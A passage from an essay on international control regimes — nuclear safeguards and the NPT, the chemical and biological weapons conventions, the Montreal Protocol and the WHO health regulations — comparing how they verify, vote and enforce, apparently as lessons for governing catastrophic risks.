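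On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and was likely to oppose the plan in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

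*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. The explanations it found for the Baruch Plan's failure include the Soviet view that the plan was an attempt to make American dominance permanent, growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. If so, dropping the veto clause would not have saved the plan.

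### The agency and the unequal treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a much more modest body. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency works. It has 178 members and a board of 35. Thirteen board members hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22. If the board concludes that a state has broken its commitments, it can report the state to the Security Council, but the agency cannot impose any penalty itself.

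The board decides most questions by majority vote, including some serious ones. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This fits Hooghe and Marks's finding that organisations with a narrow task are more willing to decide by vote.

Most of the agency's inspections stem from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other party promises never to acquire any and must accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

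About 185 states accepted these unequal terms, many because they did not want a bomb as long as their neighbours did not build one, and others because they relied on an American or Soviet security guarantee. Hatz cites the argument that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other, since both then wanted to stop the weapons spreading. A similar ban in 1946 would have preserved an American monopoly, but by 1968 the Soviet Union had its own arsenal, which the treaty allowed it to keep.

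In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because bombs are expensive and both superpowers pressed their allies not to build them. Countries that did not want nuclear weapons may also have been more likely to join the treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that parties to the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

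### Counting the material

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, therefore work much like a financial audit. A state reports how much nuclear material each plant holds and every delivery in or out. Inspectors check the records, measure samples and work out how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries in − deliveries out − closing stock

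If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 89 kg, they have to explain the missing kilogram. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The agency also needs to know how much missing material is dangerous. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out a state making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. Critics consider these figures too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

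Audits work well at a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel rods. They are less reliable at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a large plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 260 kg. That is more than 30 significant quantities. Inspectors can reduce the problem by drawing up balances more often and watching the plant continuously, but they cannot eliminate it.

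A bigger gap was that the system covered only what a state had declared. Iraq was a party to the NPT and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they found a secret enrichment programme that had employed thousands of people, some of them at the complex the agency had been inspecting.

In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take swabs, which may reveal a few particles of enriched uranium long after a room has been cleaned. The protocol is optional. More than 140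 states have brought it into force, but Iran, which signed it in 2003, never ratified it.

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, came closer to the consultants' plan of 1946, at least on paper. Under its 1957 treaty, Euratom owns all the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civilian industry. The members accepted common ownership because it took almost nothing away from them. The companies that hold the material have an unlimited right to use it, and material for defence is exempt, so Euratom did not stop France from testing a bomb in 1960. In practice, Euratom controls the material through accounts and inspectors, as the IAEA does.

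### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times and had probably produced more plutonium than it declared. So in February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea stored the waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

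A party may leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give its reasons to the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006, and by some estimates it had about 50 warheads by 2025.

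The audit worked, since inspectors noticed a small lie by North Korea within months. Enforcement then failed because no government was willing to risk a war in Korea. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, but by then North Korea had nuclear weapons.

### Iran and the bombed sites

An exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002. After inspections confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and intrusive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, objecting among other things that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, then abandoned them in steps as American sanctions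 increased.

The 2015 deal also included a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote but could not block the sanctions, much as a losing state at the World Trade Organization could no longer block a ruling on its own. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But Russia and China, two of Iran's main partners, declared the move invalid, and sanctions do little when such partners refuse to apply them.

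By then Iran's enrichment plants were in ruins. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. The inspectors have still not seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

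The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. This stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the stock was still unaccounted for. Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites for almost a year and a half, and in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged nuclear sites again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

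Iran is now debating whether to leave the NPT. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". The national security council would decide, subject to the supreme leader's final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said deputies were ready to pass an exit law urgently, the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il reported.

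Iranian advocates of withdrawal can point out that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed plants that were under IAEA safeguards, while North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked. This comparison omits that Iran had hidden sites from inspectors and was enriching uranium far beyond the needs of its one power station. Other governments may still conclude that North Korea's course is safer. Bombing was also a poor substitute for verification, because it destroyed machines that inspectors had been able to monitor and left them unable to say where the uranium is.

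### The 2026 review conference and disarmament

The NPT's parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence in the draft that said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the delegates.

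The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Viet called the outcome "disastrous". Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The failure has no legal effect, since the treaty stays in force with or without a document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time and that the conferences should not focus on such disputes.

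A more lasting grievance is that the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons, though the world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mainly through direct bargains between Washington and Moscow. Under the START treaty of 1991, each country could inspect the other's bases at short notice and post staff permanently at certain sites. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and relied on periodic inspections and exchanges of data. Both sides had to agree on any decision in its joint commission. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

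### The Security Council and Resolution 1540

When inspectors catch a state cheating, the case normally ends up at the UN Security Council. The Council has 15 members and can order sanctions or authorise force with nine votes, provided none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) votes against. Every UN member promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. For most countries this is an extreme pooling of sovereignty, because a body on which they may have no seat can impose duties on them. The permanent members have given up almost nothing, since each can veto any measure against itself or a friendly state.

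A veto can also undo enforcement that has already begun. The Council unanimously tightened its sanctions on North Korea until 2017. In March 2024, Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

The UN Security Council can act quickly when its five permanent members agree. In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts states rather than private sellers, and Pakistan had not joined it. On 28 April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, secure dangerous materials at home and control their export. A treaty with the same content could have taken a decade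 to negotiate, and states that disliked it would have stayed out. The resolution bound all states at once, including India, Israel and Pakistan, and they did not have to ratify it.

Several governments protested that 15 states had no right to legislate for the whole world. The objection has force, but the resolution asked for little beyond what most governments already wanted, since few of them benefit from terrorists having such weapons. Enforcement is also weak. A committee reads national reports and offers help, but it has no inspectors, and the Council has not punished countries for failing to pass the laws. One serious limit of the resolution as a model for governing catastrophic risks is that the five permanent members wrote the rules and could have vetoed any that threatened their own programmes.

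### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all 193 parties. Each had to give up chemical weapons and destroy any it owned, and none could join with a reservation to the main articles. The ban covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, so it automatically includes newly invented poisons.

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to check these declarations. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, though it may cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's 41-member executive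 council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal what its spies had seen and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, mostly Russian and American. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, but Russia did not finish until 2017 and the United States until July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin, a nerve agent. No other treaty has eliminated so many weapons of mass destruction under international inspection. It helped that armies had come to see chemical weapons as clumsy and of little use against well-equipped troops, and that the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks before the treaty existed.

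Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But it had hidden part of its programme, and its forces continued to drop chlorine and sarin on areas held by rebels. Fact-finding missions from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint body of the OPCW and the UN named the Syrian government as responsible for several attacks, but its work ended in 2017 when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

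In June 2018 other governments took the matter to the conference of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. The members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let the organisation's own investigators assign blame. The investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for a series of attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. These votes are among the clearest cases of pooling in arms control, because a large majority overrode a nuclear power on a sensitive matter. The penalty was mild, though, and anything harsher would have needed the Security Council's approval. The OPCW gained access to Syria's undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

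### Biological weapons and the missing inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all biological weapons and has nearly 190 parties, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can consult that state or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory.

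The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and the convention gave other states no way to find out the truth. They learned the scale of the programme from scientists who defected a decade later.

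From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their main biological facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put at risk the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research.

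The argument about cheating has some merit. Auditing plutonium works because the material is scarce and does not multiply. A few anthrax cells can grow into a dangerous stock within days, in the same equipment that makes vaccines, so inspectors have no equivalent of the significant quantity to measure. They would have to judge whether a laboratory's staff, equipment and records fit its stated purpose, which is the kind of guesswork about intentions that the consultants of 1946 distrusted.

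The argument about secrets is weaker, because the chemical industry has similar secrets and accepted inspections that let companies protect them. American defence research may have mattered more. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The United States considered this lawful because the aim was to study the threat, but an inspector might have disagreed. In 2022 the parties agreed to discuss verification again, in a working group where any one of them can block agreement.

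## The ozone treaty and the rules on epidemics

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can tighten those limits by a vote that binds all members, including those that voted against. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) can also adopt rules on epidemics by majority vote, but a government that objects in time does not have to follow them. Both arrangements deal with harm that can spread worldwide from wherever it starts, and nearly every state has joined both.

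### Tightening limits by vote

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, would drift upwards and destroy this ozone. A convention signed in Vienna in 1985 committed governments only to research and unspecified "appropriate" measures, and they added the Montreal Protocol two years later. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) points out that the danger was still largely theoretical then. British scientists had found a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it.

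The original protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. It also gave members a quick way to go further. They can "adjust" the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's lists, but must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, and no state has to ratify it.

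At first the two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption, which gave extra weight to the United States and western Europe. Members replaced that condition with the double majority in 1990. About 150 of the 198 members are developing countries, so they could now reach two-thirds by themselves but would still need more than half of the richer members.

Adjustments soon turned a partial cut into a ban, and by 1992 members had agreed that rich countries would stop using the main CFCs by 1996. The consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records adjustments adopted at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Members reached consensus each time, so no state has yet had to accept a tighter limit after losing a vote. The voting rule may still have helped, since a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason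 to settle for the best terms it can get, but that influence is hard to prove.

Adding a new chemical to the lists requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members used this slower route in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products. These gases do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate.

### Trade, money and compliance

The protocol required its members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. Members also agreed to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so refusing to ratify an amendment can also reduce its trade. A non-member can avoid the bans if the members decide that it is meeting the limits.

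Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the original chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply. But China and India stayed out, and joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries hold half the seats on its executive committee. By July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion, and donors later agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

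The treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money. A developing country that cannot meet a limit because the help has fallen short can notify the other members, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the problem.

In other cases, a committee of ten members examines the facts and looks for a friendly solution. A state can even report itself. The full membership can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty. Victor (2000) argues in *Enforcing International Law* that members weakened this procedure by designing it after most of the limits were in place. By then, governments that feared strong enforcement knew how it might hurt them and would agree only to a mild procedure.

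Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it admitted that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members adopted demands over its objection. Victor attributes Russia's later change of course to large payments and threats of trade sanctions, both from outside the formal procedure. Foreign donors paid to close Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

Smugglers caused a different problem. American taxes had made CFCs expensive, and adapting a car's air conditioning to a substitute cost $200 to $800, so garages had a motive to buy illegal supplies. According to DeSombre, only drugs were worth more to smugglers in some American ports. But she expected the trade to fade as old cars were scrapped, because new ones did not need CFCs.

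### Why almost every state joined

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the ban on trade with non-members changed the incentive to join. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose 101 countries are deciding whether to join, and joining costs each of them 10 more than it gains from its own cuts. Each country it can no longer trade with costs it another 0.2. If *k* of the other 100 countries have joined, the losses are:

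- staying out: 0.2*k*
- joining: 10 + 0.2(100 − *k*)

Joining and staying out are equally attractive when *k*, the number of members, is 75. Each country prefers to stay out when there are fewer members and to join when there are more. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point, because the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined.

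A threat like this works only if members would carry it out. Barrett thinks they would have, because factories might otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts. He writes that the restrictions never had to be imposed, unlike trade retaliation at the World Trade Organization. Since the treaty did oblige members to ban the imports, he presumably means that soon hardly any countries were left to ban them from.

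*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) gives more weight to the United States' domestic calculations. The benefit of preventing skin cancer so far exceeded the cost of replacing CFCs that the country would have gained even by acting alone. American officials estimated that acting alone would bring benefits of well over a trillion dollars and cost about $21 billion. On these figures, the United States was never in a prisoner's dilemma. The same kind of calculation made the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases look like a bad deal, and the United States rejected it.

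Many accounts add that only a few companies made CFCs and that substitutes were available, though the point about substitutes is partly hindsight. DeSombre reports that DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, once negotiations were under way. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies invested in them because the treaty guaranteed customers, and by 1988 some were announcing affordable alternatives.

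The small number of CFC producers was an advantage. These companies were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable".

Sunstein's argument explains why the United States led, but less about poorer countries, which had more urgent problems than the ozone layer. The trade ban and the fund better explain their decisions, though it is hard to tell which mattered more because both took effect at about the same time. China and India held out for money, while South Korea, which exported many goods containing CFCs, joined in 1992 partly to avoid the trade ban.

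The treaty has ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it set out to eliminate. Their concentration in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. A 2022 scientific assessment for the treaty's members projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Rich countries would probably have cut their use of CFCs without a treaty, but China and India seem much less likely to have done so when their demand for refrigerators was growing.

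### The illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and official reports showed almost no production. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and colleagues reported that since 2012 the amount in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast as before. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, which could not easily be explained by leaks from old refrigerators and buildings.

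The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team combined air samples from South Korea and Japan with wind models. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year, between 40% and 60% of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world were too far from any monitoring station.

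China stepped up inspections and closed illegal factories. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The members discussed the problem at their meetings but never formally declared China in breach.

The treaty's reporting system had missed the CFC-11 emissions because the factories were hiding them from the Chinese government too. Scientists detected the emissions because the gas lasts for decades and mixes throughout the atmosphere, so anyone with the right instruments can measure it. It also helped that China had little reason to protect the offenders, since legal substitutes were on sale and most of its manufacturers already used them.

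### What the health regulations require

The WHO's members meet each year in the World Health Assembly, which can adopt regulations by simple majority to stop diseases spreading between countries. The regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. Silence counts as consent, as it does for many shipping rules, but an outvoted government can opt out by letter.

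The Assembly adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. They took effect in 2007. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak, and answers four questions about it:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
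4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The International Health Regulations require a government to ask four questions about a disease outbreak: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. The WHO can also act on news reports or tips from doctors and ask the government to confirm them. If the government will not cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

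The WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from the affected state and a committee of experts. The affected state cannot veto the decision, so states have delegated authority over a sensitive matter.

Declaring an emergency gives the director-general little power to deal with it. The director-general then issues recommendations on testing, quarantine or travel, but they are not binding. A government that imposes stricter travel limits has to explain its reasons to the WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. The regulations contain no penalties, and disputes go to arbitration only if the states involved agree.

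### Indonesia's virus samples

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1, a strain of bird flu that scientists feared might start a pandemic. Indonesia had the most human cases of any country. *What if states don't listen?* counts 116 there between July 2005 and December 2007, with a death rate of 81%. Laboratories elsewhere needed the samples to track how the virus was changing and to prepare vaccines.

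Indonesia had been giving away virus samples through the WHO's laboratory network, and then learned that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine. In a pandemic, rich countries would probably buy most of the supply. The Indonesian government claimed sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory and wanted a share of the benefits. The health regulations did not settle the matter, because they clearly require states to share information about an outbreak but do not mention samples.

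The dispute ended in 2011, when the Assembly approved a framework under which countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, companies that use the viruses sign contracts to supply the WHO with some of their vaccines or other products, and manufacturers help pay for the laboratory network. The contracts are legally binding, although the framework is not a treaty.

The essay presents Indonesia as a state that simply refuses to cooperate, the kind of case in which it argues that limits on sovereignty are necessary. Indonesia's refusal was dangerous, but it came with demands, and other governments eventually met some of them. The case therefore fits better in the essay's scheme as a lack of incentive to cooperate.

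### The test of COVID-19

The health regulations did not produce an early warning in December 2019. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local government website, and had to ask China for details. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome several days before a scientist in Shanghai published it on 11 January 2020. China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

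The expert committee was divided when it first met. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January and advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but many countries imposed them anyway. Most governments were slow to take other precautions. An independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month.

*What if states don't listen?* argues that states ignored the WHO's advice because they had too little incentive to follow it. It says that publicly criticising governments had little effect, partly because a state that ignores the advice can still count on the WHO's help. Withholding that help would let the virus survive in one country and return to the others.

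Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly told the world about Omicron, a new variant of the virus, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The WHO criticised the bans but could not stop them. A government that saw this would have a reason to delay reporting the next variant.

The COVID-19 pandemic does not show that binding orders from the WHO would have saved lives. The WHO's early advice against travel restrictions now looks mistaken for at least some countries. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had one of the lowest death rates in the world. The WHO was also slow to recommend masks for the public and to accept how easily the virus spread through the air. If every state had had to follow the same advice, fewer could have tried something better. The case for a binding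 duty to share information is stronger, because a late report harms other countries and they cannot correct for it.

### New rules after the pandemic

Governments have since changed the regulations and negotiated a new treaty. The amendments, which the Assembly adopted in June 2024, create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee of member states to help with implementation. The committee cannot punish anyone, and the WHO's recommendations are still only advice. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not objected. The United States and Italy were among those that objected. American officials argued that the amendments threatened national sovereignty, though nothing in them lets the WHO order a lockdown.

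The United States, which had been the WHO's largest donor, was by then already leaving. It gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later. The organisation's constitution has no exit clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw with a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed. According to the WHO, the United States left owing about $260 million.

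The Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement legally binds the states that ratify it to prepare for pandemics and share medical technology. It also says that it gives the WHO no authority to change national laws or to order travel bans, vaccinations or lockdowns. This provision was partly a response to a campaign in several countries which claimed that the agreement would give the WHO these powers.

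No state can join the agreement yet, because governments left the hardest part for an annex and decided not to open the agreement for signature until they had adopted that annex. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex would extend the bargain over flu viruses to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share.

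Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. In September they still disagreed about which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases to include, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership in November, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

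After two more weeks of talks, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said negotiators had made considerable progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). They now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

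### Why only one of them could bind outvoted states

A government that joined the Montreal Protocol could estimate the worst that might happen if it was outvoted. Other members could make it give up certain industrial chemicals sooner than it wanted, but they could not add new chemicals without its consent. Rules on epidemics can affect borders, schools, religious services and how the police treat people who break quarantine, and nobody can predict which of these the next disease will involve. This contrast fits Hooghe and Marks's finding about organisations with a narrow task.

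The ozone treaty also protected the likely losers. Neither rich nor poor countries could impose a tighter limit without a majority of the other group, and poor countries could expect help with the cost. Each state has one vote in the Health Assembly, so poor countries could outvote rich ones on sharing vaccines. Rich countries would be unlikely to accept such a vote as binding while their own citizens were waiting for the same doses.

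The ozone treaty and the health regulations differ most in what happens to a state that stays out. A country that left the ozone treaty to escape a decision would lose access to the members' market for the chemicals and products containing them. Members gained by enforcing this, because it kept production from moving abroad. But if the WHO's members cut off a country that rejected the health regulations, they would lose information about its outbreaks and leave its people without help, which would put their own citizens at risk. In practice, countries have imposed travel and trade restrictions on states that reported an outbreak, including South Africa, which had followed the regulations.

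## What made the arrangements work, and what differs for catastrophic risks

The main arrangements compare as follows on duties, judges, votes, penalties and exit.

| Arrangement | Duty accepted | Who judges | Can members outvote a state? | What follows a breach | Leaving, and what it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions | Humane treatment of prisoners, the wounded and civilians; some reservations | The parties, through national courts | No | Retaliation within limits; trials if a government holds them | A year's notice, longer in wartime; nobody has left |
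| Landmine ban | No mines at all; no reservations | The parties | No | Criticism | Six months' notice, but not during a war; five have left |
| International Criminal Court | Arrest and hand over suspects; no reservations | The court's judges | Only on some amendments, at a very high threshold | A finding against the state, but no penalty | A year's notice; earlier crimes stay within reach |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Tariff limits and equal treatment; reservations restricted | Panels, though a loser can now block a ruling by appealing | In theory, but members decide by consensus | The winner may raise tariffs, partly at its own expense | Six months' notice; guaranteed access to markets |
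| European Union (EU) | Common laws on trade and much else; some opt-outs | The Court of Justice and national courts | Yes, routinely, but not on tax or foreign policy | Fines, which can come out of EU funds | Normally two years' notice; membership of the single market |
| UN human rights treaties | Respect for the rights of people at home; many reservations | Expert committees without binding powers | No | Criticism | Varies by treaty; costs little |
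| European Convention on Human Rights | Mainly civil and political rights; limited reservations | A court that individuals can use | On supervising judgments, not on the text | Compensation and supervision; at worst expulsion | Six months' notice; standing in Europe |
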